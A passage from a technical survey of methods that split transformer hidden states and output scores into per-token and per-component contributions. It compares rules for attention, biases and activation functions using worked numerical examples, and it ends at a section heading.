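Suppose that $y_t = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(3, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The Manhattan length of $y_t$ is 4, and its Manhattan distances from the three vectors are 0, 2 and 6. The numerators are then 4, 2 and 0, and the scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Scoring by Euclidean length would give the last two tokens 0.24 each, even though their vectors point in opposite directions. ALTI gives the last token a score of 0, so its scores don't distinguish a token whose vector opposes the output from one that is absent.

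In the ALTI paper, adding the second normalisation to the method made almost no difference. How much a component matters to the analysis therefore depends partly on the scoring rule.

### What the scalars lose

GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each vector to a single number before moving to the next layer. Suppose a token's vector after the first layer is $(3, 1)$, the sum of $(3, 0)$ from word A and $(0, 1)$ from word B. ALTI's score for A is 75 per cent, and so is A's share of the total length. In the next layer, a head copies from this token, but its value matrix keeps only the second entry, so it copies $(0, 1)$, which comes entirely from B. Rollout has kept only the percentages, so it attributes 75 per cent of the copied vector to A.

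Cancellation causes the same kind of error. If a word contributes $(1, 0)$ to one token and $(-1, 0)$ to another, and a later head averages the two, its contributions cancel. Rollout still assigns the word a positive score because it multiplies and adds positive scores.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) abandoned rollout for this reason and kept the vectors separate through the whole network. This helped in masking tests even when the method left out the feed-forward layers and the biases.

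### One vector per input token

The method is a recursion. At every position $t$ we store one vector for each input token $u$, written $x_{t\leftarrow u}$, and one more for the biases, so that

$$x_t = \sum_u x_{t\leftarrow u} + x_{t\leftarrow\text{bias}}$$

holds after every step. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, derive the recursion for pre-norm language models. At the start, $x_{t\leftarrow t}$ is the input embedding of token $t$, including its positional encoding. All the other vectors are zero.

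The first step is normalisation. With $m(\cdot)$ for the mean of a vector's entries and $s_t$ for the standard deviation of the complete vector $x_t$,

$$n_{t\leftarrow u} = g\odot\frac{x_{t\leftarrow u} - m(x_{t\leftarrow u})\vec 1}{s_t}$$

$$n_{t\leftarrow\text{bias}} = g\odot\frac{x_{t\leftarrow\text{bias}} - m(x_{t\leftarrow\text{bias}})\vec 1}{s_t} + b$$

Each part loses its own mean, and the normalisation's bias $b$ goes into the bias vector.

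Attention then moves the parts between positions, using the weights recorded in the forward pass:

$$a_{t\leftarrow u} = \sum_k\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{k,t,j}\,Z_k\,n_{j\leftarrow u}$$

$$a_{t\leftarrow\text{bias}} = \sum_k\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{k,t,j}\,Z_k\,n_{j\leftarrow\text{bias}} + \beta$$

As before, $Z_k$ is head $k$'s value matrix followed by its output block, and $\beta$ collects the value and output biases. The recursion differs from the component split in how it labels what attention copies. When token 5 copies from token 3, and token 3's vector already contains something from token 1, that piece keeps the label 1, whereas the component split would count it towards attention.

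The residual connection adds $a_{t\leftarrow u}$ to $x_{t\leftarrow u}$. A second normalisation and the feed-forward layer follow. To divide the output of that layer's activation function among the input tokens, Oh and Schuler use the tangent line at the point where the model evaluated the function, which keeps the sum exact. After the last layer and the final normalisation, the matrix that scores the possible next tokens turns each $x_{t\leftarrow u}$ into token $u$'s contribution to those scores, as it does for the terms of a component split.

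In the example with words A and B, the recursion passes $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ separately through the head's value matrix. The matrix maps the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the recursion attributes all of the head's output to B.

### Source, translation so far, and biases

To separate the source sentence from the translation so far, Mickus and Vázquez keep three vectors per position instead of one for every word:

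$$e_t = e_t^{\text{src}} + e_t^{\text{tgt}} + e_t^{\text{bias}}$$

At the start, $e_t^{\text{tgt}}$ is the decoder's input embedding and the other two are zero. Each sublayer of the decoder then adds to them as follows:

| Sublayer | Source vector | Translation vector | Bias vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Source vectors copied from the translation's tokens | Translation vectors copied from the same tokens | Their bias vectors, plus the sublayer's own biases |
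| Cross-attention | Everything copied from the encoder | Nothing | The sublayer's own biases |
| Feed-forward | Output from the source vector | Output from the translation vector | Output from the bias vector, plus biases and the constants of the tangent lines |

The normalisation after each addition rescales all three vectors in the same way. Mickus and Vázquez put the whole mean shift into the bias vector, whereas Oh and Schuler subtract each part's own mean from it.

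The split in the first row of the table deals with the problem that the component split left open, because source information stays in the source vector even when self-attention copies it from one English token to another. But the source vector includes all of the encoder's output, even the biases added in the encoder's layers, so some of what counts as "source" would be there whatever the Russian sentence was.

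In a footnote, Mickus and Vázquez caution that their decomposition doesn't fully separate the individual tokens. This is partly because it groups tokens, so it gives no separate figure for each Russian word. They also note that the slopes of the tangent lines depend on the whole hidden vector, which already mixes every token. The factor that multiplies the source vector in a feed-forward layer therefore depends partly on the translation so far.

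### Where the biases go

Keeping the biases in a separate vector avoids assigning them to unrelated words. But this vector is more complicated than the bias term of the component split, which lies in a small fixed subspace. In the token split, later attention and feed-forward layers process the biases of earlier layers with weights and slopes that vary by sentence, so the small bound on dimensions no longer applies and the bias vector indirectly carries some information about the input.

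Other researchers leave out some or all of the biases. GlobEnc omits the normalisation biases, and the derivation of ALTI omits the value bias for simplicity. Kobayashi and colleagues include the value bias in $f(x_j)$, which divides it among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. The shares add up to the full bias because the weights sum to one, but heavily attended tokens are credited with more of a constant that doesn't depend on any token.

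DecompX divides every bias among the input tokens. If $z_u$ is token $u$'s part just before the model adds the bias $b$, the token receives the fraction

$$\omega_u = \frac{|b\cdot z_u|}{\sum_{u'}|b\cdot z_{u'}|}$$

of $b$. For $b = (1, 1)$ and parts $(3, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, the dot products are 3 and −1. The first token gets three quarters of the bias and its part becomes $(3.75, 0.75)$. The second gets a quarter, and its part becomes $(0.25, -0.75)$. The sum is $(4, 0)$, as it should be.

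Modarressi and colleagues argue that a bias should go mostly to vectors that are long and aligned with it. But their rule uses the absolute value, so it also gives a share to a vector that points the opposite way, as in this example. They chose the rule after preliminary tests and say that other rules are possible. It is useful because the tokens' contributions then add up exactly to the classifier's score, so a positive number means that a word supported the prediction. In masking tests, including the biases made little difference.

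### The cost in memory

An ordinary forward pass over $N$ tokens stores $N$ hidden vectors of $d$ numbers at each layer. Splitting each hidden vector into one vector per input token raises this to $N \times N \times d$ numbers. *DePass* gives this size for its version of the recursion, which runs on Llama and Qwen models. The OPT model that Oh and Schuler studied has a context window of 2,048 tokens. At that length, with vectors of 768 numbers, the ordinary pass stores 1.6 million numbers per layer, or about 6 megabytes at four bytes each. The full split stores 3.2 billion, or about 13 gigabytes. In a decoder, nearly half of these are zero because no token receives anything from later ones.

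*DePass* describes the overhead as minimal because the parts can go through the network in parallel, but this saves time, not memory. Oh and Schuler list the extra computation as a limitation of their method, since it breaks up matrix multiplications that standard software has highly optimised. The three-way split only triples the storage, regardless of sentence length. Rollout needs even less storage, with one $N \times N$ matrix of scores per layer.

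### What frozen attention weights hide

All these methods treat the attention weights as given. Suppose a head gives words A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but would have given them 0.5 each if a third word, C, hadn't shaped the query. The head's output is $0.9f(A) + 0.1f(B)$, and the split credits it entirely to A and B, even though C changed it considerably. In a translation decoder, the translation so far likewise gets no credit for influencing which Russian words cross-attention focuses on.

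Checking that the terms add up can't reveal this omission. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) froze the attention weights, normalisations and activation functions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, and reproduced their output vectors almost exactly as a linear function of the input embeddings. Such a function matches the model only at the input used to record the frozen quantities. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image-generating transformers, similarly notes that when it freezes attention, the value vectors still respond to a change in the input but the attention weights do not.

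*Every Component Is a Lookup* passes credit for a single output score back through the weights, dividing the credit for each attended token equally among the query, the key and the value. Its main test uses prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". Earlier research had found that some heads copy a name to the output, and that others adjust the queries of these copying heads so that the copying heads avoid the repeated name. Tracing credit only through the values leads back to what the copying heads read, but misses the heads that adjust their queries. When credit was traced through the queries instead, those heads typically ranked first. The equal division is a convention, although the paper reports that its results hold under other choices. The method also gives each word a score rather than a vector, so it cannot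 replace the terms of a linear decomposition.

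## Dividing the output of the feed-forward layers

To trace a hidden vector back to the input words, an analyst needs a rule for handling the activation function in every feed-forward layer. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives from the different words and applies the function to the total. If a rule divides a neuron's output among the words, applying it to every neuron divides the output of the whole layer.

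Take a neuron that uses swish, the activation function in the translation models of Mickus and Vázquez:

$$g(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a neuron with a swish activation receives 3 from word A and −2 from word B, and has no bias. Its total input is 1, so it outputs 0.731. If we apply swish to each word's number separately, we get 2.858 and −0.238, which add up to 2.619. The actual output differs from this sum by −1.888. This difference arises only when both words are present, so neither word is responsible for it alone. Any rule that divides the output into parts that add up exactly must include this difference in one or more of the parts.

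Below, $z_u$ is the number that the neuron receives from word $u$, $z$ is the total, and $c_u$ is the part of the output $g(z)$ that a rule assigns to word $u$.

### How far the layers are from linear

The problem would disappear if trained feed-forward layers behaved like linear maps. Mickus and colleagues thought this possible because ReLU and GELU are almost linear for large positive inputs, and a trained model might mostly use that range. To test it, they ran BERT base on 10,000 random sentences, almost 900,000 tokens in total, from the English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. For each feed-forward layer, they standardised the inputs and outputs and fitted a least-squares regression from one to the other. As mentioned earlier, the regressions left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They concluded that BERT uses the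 non-linearity.

They held out no tokens when fitting the regressions, which can only make the linear map look more accurate than it is. The effect must be small, though, because there were over a thousand tokens for each of BERT's 768 dimensions. A more serious limitation is that the amount of unexplained variance doesn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on the unexplained part.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured that dependence in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. Balogh fitted a linear map to one feed-forward layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, put the map in the layer's place, and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The cost varied enormously:

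| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

A linear map can replace many feed-forward layers with little loss in performance, at least one at a time, but a few layers depend heavily on their non-linearity. This is compatible with the BERT result, since the residual connection bypasses the replaced layer and later layers may correct some of the error. But Balogh did not test BERT, so we don't know how much the unexplained variance matters for BERT's performance.

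Whether a word needs the non-linearity depends on its context, so an analyst can't set aside a fixed list of difficult words and treat the rest as linear. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium did consistently worse, and then looked at the same tokens in other Wikipedia articles. The penalty for using the linear map on a token had a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets of articles. Of the tokens that turned up again, more than a quarter did better with the linear map.

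A fitted map cannot give an exact decomposition of the original network, because its terms add up to the output of a slightly different one. One could instead change the network itself, as Baroni and colleagues did when they removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2. With a little fine-tuning, Balogh permanently replaced five of GPT-2 Medium's 24 feed-forward layers without increasing perplexity, but the analyst would still need a rule for dividing the output of the other nineteen.

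### The tangent line

Oh and Schuler replace the activation function by its tangent line at the total $z$ that the model actually computed. The slope of this line is $g'(z)$, and each word's number is multiplied by it:

$$c_u = g'(z)\,z_u$$

$$c_{\text{bias}} = g'(z)\,z_{\text{bias}} + \big[\,g(z) - g'(z)\,z\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the tangent line's intercept, which goes into the bias vector along with the model's own biases. Mickus and Vázquez use the same rule.

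In the example the slope is 0.928. Word A gets $3\times0.928 = 2.783$, word B gets −1.855, and the intercept is −0.197. The three add up to 0.731. The neuron has no bias, but the rule still adds −0.197 to the bias vector. For swish, the intercept works out as

$$-z^2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\,\big(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\big)$$

which is never positive and changes with the input. The "bias" vector of a swish model therefore contains something from the curvature of thousands of neurons, in addition to the constants that the model learned.

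Oh and Schuler say that the decomposition is exact for any activation function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and therefore needs no approximations. This includes ReLU, which has no tangent at zero. But their derivation calls the same step a "local linear approximation", and that description deserves more attention. The tangent line meets the curve at $z = 1$, so the sum has no error. Reading 2.783 as the effect of word A, however, means using the line at a different point. Without A, the neuron would receive −2, where the line gives −2.052 and swish gives −0.238. The output would fall by 0.969, about a third of the amount attributed to A.

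The rule is much more accurate for small contributions, because the tangent stays close to the curve near $z$. If a hundred words each contribute a little to a neuron, the tangent predicts the effect of removing any one of them quite well. The prediction is less accurate for a word that dominates the total, which is often the kind of word an analyst cares about.

### A line through the origin

DecompX also uses a straight line, but draws it from the origin to the point $(z, g(z))$:

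$$c_u = \frac{g(z)}{z}\,z_u$$

Since the line has no intercept, nothing is left over for the bias vector. In the example the slope is 0.731, so A gets 2.193 and B gets −1.462. The rule works for ReLU, GELU and swish because all three return zero when the input is zero.

For a single neuron, the tangent and the origin line divide the credit between A and B in the same ratio, 3 to −2. The scale of the credits differs by an amount that varies from neuron to neuron, so the resulting vectors at the layer's output can point in different directions. With swish, the two rules can also give credits of opposite sign. Suppose A contributes 1 and B contributes −3, so that the total is −2 and the output is −0.238. The origin line has a slope of 0.119, so A gets a credit of 0.119. Swish falls slightly as its input rises towards −1.28, so the tangent at −2 has a slope of −0.091, and A gets −0.091. Removing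 A would raise the output by 0.096, so the tangent rule is nearly right here and the origin rule gives the wrong sign.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, derived their rule from integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. The method starts from a baseline, here zero for every word, and raises all the inputs together in a straight line to their real values, adding up how much of the change in output comes from each input. They describe this as a decomposition without approximation and call DecompX's approach a coarse linear approximation.

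For this particular function the two rules are the same. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the total is $\alpha z$, so

$$c_u = z_u\int_0^1 g'(\alpha z)\,d\alpha = z_u\,\frac{g(z)-g(0)}{z} = z_u\,\frac{g(z)}{z}$$

The last step uses $g(0)=0$. Given the same inputs, integrated gradients from zero and the line through the origin produce identical numbers, so it makes no sense to call one exact and the other approximate. The formula would also have saved some computation, since Kobayashi and colleagues evaluated the integral numerically. They warn that their analysis would need a lot of computing power for models with billions of parameters.

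### The detached Jacobian

The origin rule appears a third time in a method that linearises a whole language model at once. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that shows how each number in the output vector responds to a small change in each number of the input embeddings. Golden freezes the non-linear quantities by detaching them, which makes the software treat them as constants when it computes the derivatives. The model's output stays the same, but the derivatives include only the paths that remain linear.

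Swish is a product of $z$ and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. Detaching the sigmoid leaves a line with slope $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = g(z)/z$, which is the origin rule. The result is one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, with

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the token's input embedding and $y$ is the model's final output vector. There is no bias vector because most of these models have no biases.

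Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models, the largest being a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices closely reproduced the output vectors of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The relative error, defined as the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the output, was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. Multiplying the same embeddings by the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output, because a tangent to a curved function also needs an intercept.

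An error of one in a million sounds like strong evidence that the matrices capture what the model does. It is really evidence that the code is correct. Join all the input embeddings into one long vector $x$. The matrix

$$\frac{y\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

also turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, and anyone can write it down without looking inside the network. Infinitely many other matrices do so too, and reconstruction at one input can't choose between them. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian fails even for nearby inputs.

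### Neurons with a gate

Many of these newer models add a further complication. Their feed-forward layers use SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \big(\mathrm{swish}(xW_G)\odot xW_U\big)W_D$$

The matrix $W_G$ produces a gate and $W_U$ produces a value. Every word can affect both, so an analyst has to divide the credit between the gate and the value before dividing it among the words.

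Suppose the gate receives 3 from A and −2 from B, as before, while the value receives 1 from A and 3 from B. The output is $0.731\times4 = 2.924$. Golden detaches the whole swish factor, so the output is divided in proportion to the contributions to the value, and A gets 0.731 and B gets 2.193. One could just as well hold the value constant at 4 and use the origin rule to divide the gate, which gives A 8.773 and B −5.848. Splitting the credit equally between the two paths gives A 4.752 and B −1.828.

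Each of the three divisions adds up to 2.924, but they differ on which word helped. Golden's choice has the same limitation as frozen attention weights, since it gives a word no credit for opening the gate.

### Does ReLU avoid the problem?

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, restricted their method to ReLU, where the choice between the tangent and the line through the origin seems to disappear because the two lines are the same. They write ReLU as multiplication by a diagonal matrix with a one for every active neuron (one whose total input is positive) and a zero for every inactive one.

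They also prove that a linear function has only one decomposition in which each input's contribution to itself is itself and contributions pass unchanged through sums and matrix multiplications. But a ReLU network is linear only if we hold the pattern of ones and zeros fixed, and all the words together determine that pattern. If a ReLU receives 3 from A and −2 from B, the decomposition attributes 3 to A, although removing A would lower the output by only 1. The theorem shows that the decomposition is unique once the pattern is fixed, but not that fixing the pattern is the only reasonable approach.

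There are other exact splits even for ReLU. Mickus and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could treat the non-linearity as an offset:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$$

The offset rule keeps each word's original number and puts the correction in a separate term. If A contributes 2 and B contributes −3, the neuron is inactive, and Yang and colleagues credit both words with zero. The offset rule gives them 2 and −3, with an offset of 1. Both splits again add up exactly to the neuron's output of zero.

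Yang and colleagues themselves found their unique decomposition unsatisfactory in one respect. Whether a neuron passes on its bias depends on the words, so the bias vector picks up some of their influence. They therefore define a second decomposition, in which the bias gets only what it would have produced alone, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{\text{bias}})$. The words share the remainder, either in proportion to their signed contributions or in proportion to the absolute values. Here is what happens to a neuron that receives 3 from A, −2 from B and −0.5 from its bias, with an output of 0.5:

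| Rule of Yang and colleagues | A | B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decomposition | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Bias separated, signed proportions | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bias separated, absolute proportions | 2.7 | −2.2 | 0 |

They call the signed version consistent because, if we treat two words as a single group, the group's credit equals the sum of the words' separate credits. They prove that no other way of dividing the remainder has this property. But the signed proportions become very large when the words' contributions nearly cancel, so in those cases they switch to absolute values, which are stable but not consistent.

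The restriction to ReLU also meant that Yang and colleagues had to modify one of their models. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT that they used for sentiment classification, was built with GELU. They replaced GELU with ReLU during fine-tuning, so their explanations describe the modified model. Their translation model needed no such change. They say that the method runs into difficulty with functions like sigmoid and tanh.

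### Sharing out the output by softmax

*DePass* takes the neuron's output as given and uses a softmax to distribute it:

$$c_u = g(z)\,\frac{e^{z_u}}{\sum_{u'}e^{z_{u'}}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the credits always sum to $g(z)$, whatever the activation function. In the swish example, A's weight is 0.993, so A gets a credit of 0.726 and B gets 0.005.

With this rule, every word's credit has the same sign as the neuron's output. B pushed the output down sharply, yet it gets a small positive credit. Words that contributed nothing also get credit, because $e^0 = 1$. If we add ten words that each send zero to the neuron, the output doesn't change, but A's credit falls from 0.726 to 0.486 and the ten words together get 0.242.

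The credits also depend on how the analyst groups the input. *DePass* reports scores for a prompt about the actress Danielle Darrieux, whose surname the model splits into three tokens. Scored separately, the tokens get 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, a total of 6.05. Treated as one unit from the start, the surname gets 4.12. This violates the consistency that Yang and colleagues ask for. The tangent and origin-line rules would have given the surname the sum of its tokens' scores, since both multiply every part by the same slope.

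*DePass* states the formula for a layer without a gate, but the Llama 3 models in its experiments have gated layers. The formula alone doesn't specify whether the softmax should use the words' contributions to the gate or to the value.

### Several exact answers for one neuron

Another candidate comes from game theory. The Shapley value treats the words as players who join one at a time, and averages the change that each makes over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero, A either joins first and raises the output from 0 to 2.858, or joins after B and raises it from −0.238 to 0.731. The average is

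$$\tfrac12\,(2.858 + 0.969) = 1.914$$

and the same calculation for B gives −1.183. This amounts to giving each word its own separate output and then half of the joint difference of −1.888.

The table compares the rules for the swish neuron. Its last row gives the real effect of each word, which is the output with both words minus the output without that word.

| Rule | Word A | Word B | Left over |
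|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line | 2.783 | −1.855 | −0.197 |
| Line through the origin | 2.193 | −1.462 | 0 |
| Offset | 3.000 | −2.000 | −0.269 |
| Shapley value | 1.914 | −1.183 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.726 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Removing the word | 0.969 | −2.127 | |

Each of the first five rows adds up to 0.731. They would all pass a numerical check like the one Mickus and Vázquez ran, so exactness can't be a reason to prefer one. The softmax rule is closest to the real effect of removal for word A but furthest from it for word B, where the offset rule is closest.

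The two numbers in the last row sum to about −1.16 rather than 0.731, because removing either word also removes the effect that depends on both. A rule whose credits add up to the output therefore can't give the effect of removing each word, except where the words don't interact or the discrepancies happen to cancel. All five rules describe one output exactly, but each is only an approximation when used to predict what the model would do without a word.

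### Reasons for choosing a rule

*Every Component Is a Lookup* makes a similar complaint about relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a score backwards through a network. It objects that different propagation rules give different scores, with no way to say what a score means or which rule is better. But its own method also needs a rule, which divides a neuron's credit among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to the total, as the origin line does. In the swish example, that would give A 300 per cent and B −200 per cent. The method sets a minimum for the denominator to stop such figures from growing without limit, so the credit no longer adds up exactly.

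Researchers who use the tangent rule point out that it applies to almost any activation function, needs only one forward pass, and has a clear meaning for small changes. Oh and Schuler prefer to keep a separate vector for whatever they can't easily trace to a word. The origin line leaves no remainder, which suits DecompX because that method keeps no separate bias vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues considered Shapley values but found them too slow. The exact calculation needs every combination of words, and even sampled versions took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token sentence in the smallest BERT model, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short sentences, the two methods gave similar results for how much each part of the layer changes the mixing of tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that their conclusions don't depend on the choice of method. The evidence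 is reassuring but limited, because it comes from a tiny model and compares layer-level summaries rather than the credit given to individual words.

Besides arguing from consistency, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much is lost by freezing the attention weights and standard deviations. They compared the average size of the gradients that reach the input through these quantities with the average size of those that arrive by other paths. In sentiment classification the averages were 0.0006 and 10.35, so freezing seems to lose almost nothing. In English–German translation they were 2.26 and 15.05, so the loss is harder to dismiss. Gradients measure only the effects of small changes, so we can't infer from even the first comparison what would happen if someone deleted a word.

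*DePass* acknowledges that its softmax is a heuristic, but defends it because it did better than two linear alternatives when the researchers masked the highest-scoring words. Golden argues that the matrices are interpretable, because their main directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" from the prompt, and "most", the model's prediction. Both are better arguments than exactness, because a bad rule could fail these tests.

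In the three-way input split of Mickus and Vázquez, the lengths and directions of the source and translation vectors depend partly on the choice of rule. If they had used the line through the origin instead of the tangent, the same model translating the same sentence would have given different vectors, and the bias vector would not have included the intercepts.

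## Turning contribution vectors into numbers

Each term of a decomposition has hundreds of entries, so researchers usually reduce it to a single number before comparing words, layers or models. Which number they need depends on what they want to know:

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| How long is the term compared with the hidden vector? | Norm ratio |
| Does it point in the same direction? | Cosine |
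| What fraction of the hidden vector does it supply, measured along that vector's own direction? | Share |
| How much does it add to the score of a particular next token? | Vocabulary projection |
| How much less likely would that token be if we subtracted the term from the final scores? | ΔLP |
| Between which layers does the token's probability rise? | IG-Lens |

### Length, direction and share

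For a term $z$ of a hidden vector $e$, Mickus and Vázquez compute

$$\text{norm ratio} = \frac{\|z\|}{\|e\|}\qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{z\cdot e}{\|z\|\,\|e\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The share, which Mickus and colleagues had earlier used to study BERT, is the product of the two:

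$$\text{share} = \text{norm ratio}\times\text{cosine} = \frac{z\cdot e}{\|e\|^2}$$

The shares of all the terms add up to one. The dot product distributes over addition, so if $e = z_1 + \dots + z_n$, then

$$\sum_i \frac{z_i\cdot e}{\|e\|^2} = \frac{(z_1+\dots+z_n)\cdot e}{\|e\|^2} = \frac{e\cdot e}{\|e\|^2} = 1$$

For the one-sublayer normalisation example, whose hidden vector has length 2, the numbers are:

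| Term | Norm ratio | Cosine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.866 | 0.289 | 0.25 |
| Sublayer output | 1.118 | 0.671 | 0.75 |
| Mean shift | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |

The norm ratios add up to 2.69 rather than 1 because the terms point in different directions and partly cancel. The mean shift is 71 per cent as long as the hidden vector, but its share is zero because the two are at right angles. Removing it would still make the vector 22 per cent longer and noticeably change its direction (the cosine with the original would be 0.82).

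If we subtract each term's own mean from it, as Oh and Schuler do, the mean shift disappears. The norm ratios of the other two terms become 0.79 and 1.06, but their shares remain 0.25 and 0.75 only because the example has equal gains and no bias, which puts the mean shift at right angles to the result. If the first entry had a gain of 2, the shares would be 0.70 for the input, 0.60 for the sublayer and −0.30 for the mean shift. Subtracting each term's own mean would then change the input's share to 0.55 and the sublayer's to 0.45. So in a real model the shares also depend on whether the analyst subtracts the mean from each term or keeps the mean shift as a separate term.

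The choice of comparison vector also matters. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each sublayer's output with the running sum before the output was added. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs' length relative to that sum dropped sharply around the middle of the network, and at about the same depth the cosines changed from mostly negative to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing information, a positive one as strengthening it, and one near zero as writing something new. They warn that an output may do several of these at once, and that the cosine would not show the new part.

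*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models by the depth at which the average cosine turns positive, but describes the cosine as taken with the running sum after the sublayer's output is added, rather than before. The two versions can differ in sign. If the running sum is $(1, 0)$ and a sublayer adds $(-0.5, 2)$, the cosine is −0.24 with the old sum and 0.88 with the new one.

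### Terms that cancel

Shares add up to one, but unlike ordinary percentages of a whole, they can be negative or greater than one. For example, if $e = (1, 1)$ is the sum of $(10, 1)$ and $(-9, 0)$, the shares are 5.5 and −4.5, and both terms are more than six times as long as $e$. A term can therefore have a large share even when another term cancels almost all of it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $z$ was still present in the running sum $e$ at later points, using

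$$\frac{z\cdot e}{\|z\|^2}$$

This measure is the cosine divided by the norm ratio, whereas the share is the cosine multiplied by that ratio. For one head in the first layer, the measure stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output, and together they removed about 90 per cent of it. When the researchers hid that output from the value inputs of these six heads, the measure stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore reading the first head's output and cancelling it, rather than opposing it by coincidence.

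ALTI uses a distance instead of Euclidean length because length ignores direction and a few very large entries can dominate it. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* reports that the terms are more spread out than the hidden vectors they make up, especially in early layers, so direction helps to tell the terms apart.

Large entries dominate Euclidean length because it squares them. If a vector has 511 entries of size 1 and one of size 30, the large entry makes up 64 per cent of the squared length but only 6 per cent of the Manhattan length. Shares have the same weakness, so a term's share of this vector would mostly reflect its contribution to one entry out of 512. Mickus and Vázquez also tried Euclidean distance and the share in preliminary experiments, but left both out of the paper for simplicity.

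### From hidden vectors to word scores

None of these numbers involves the model's output. But a sum for the final hidden vector is also a sum for the scores, or logits, of the possible next tokens. If $w_y$ is the row for token $y$ in the model's final output matrix, the token's score is

$$w_y\cdot e = \sum_i w_y\cdot z_i$$

The number $w_y\cdot z_i$ is the vocabulary projection of term $z_i$ for token $y$. Researchers also call this method direct logit attribution.

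Suppose a token in the normalisation example has the output row $(1, 1, 0, 1)$. Its score is 1.41, with 0.71 from the input, 2.83 from the sublayer and −2.12 from the mean shift. The mean shift has zero share in the hidden vector, yet it lowers the score by more than the score's final value. This is possible because the share measures a term along $e$, while the projection measures it along $w_y$. For the same reason, a short term can matter a great deal to a prediction if it points in the right direction, although Mickus and Vázquez suggest that a term with a small norm ratio should be unimportant.

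One can also project a whole hidden vector from an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo language models, and that layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned transformation at each layer. Individual terms have the same problem, because an early sublayer may produce output for later layers to use, and the tokens that this output happens to favour may have nothing to do with the sublayer's function.

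Janiak and colleagues showed how misleading this can be with the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L correctly continued with "bottom". According to the projection, the first-layer head, whose output later heads mostly erase, favoured "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and the projection hardly changed. The head's output happened to lie in a direction that favoured "bottom" largely regardless of the prompt.

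Cancellation also affects any attempt to count how many components a prediction depends on. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split its scores among 46,080 components, each a feed-forward neuron or one channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, the negative contributions added up to twenty times the net score. Across eighteen models the median was seven times. The number of components needed to reach 90 per cent of the total depended on which total Oskin used:

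| Total | Components needed (median of 115 predictions) |
|---|---|
| Net score | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values of all contributions | 23,971 |

Oskin prefers the net score, arguing that most of the cancelling contributions are a by-product of moving information between layers. The choice of score changes the result by a factor of more than 400. The 53 components reach 90 per cent of the net score only if we let the thousands of remaining positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. We can't tell from the sum whether the model could do without those contributions.

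### The final normalisation

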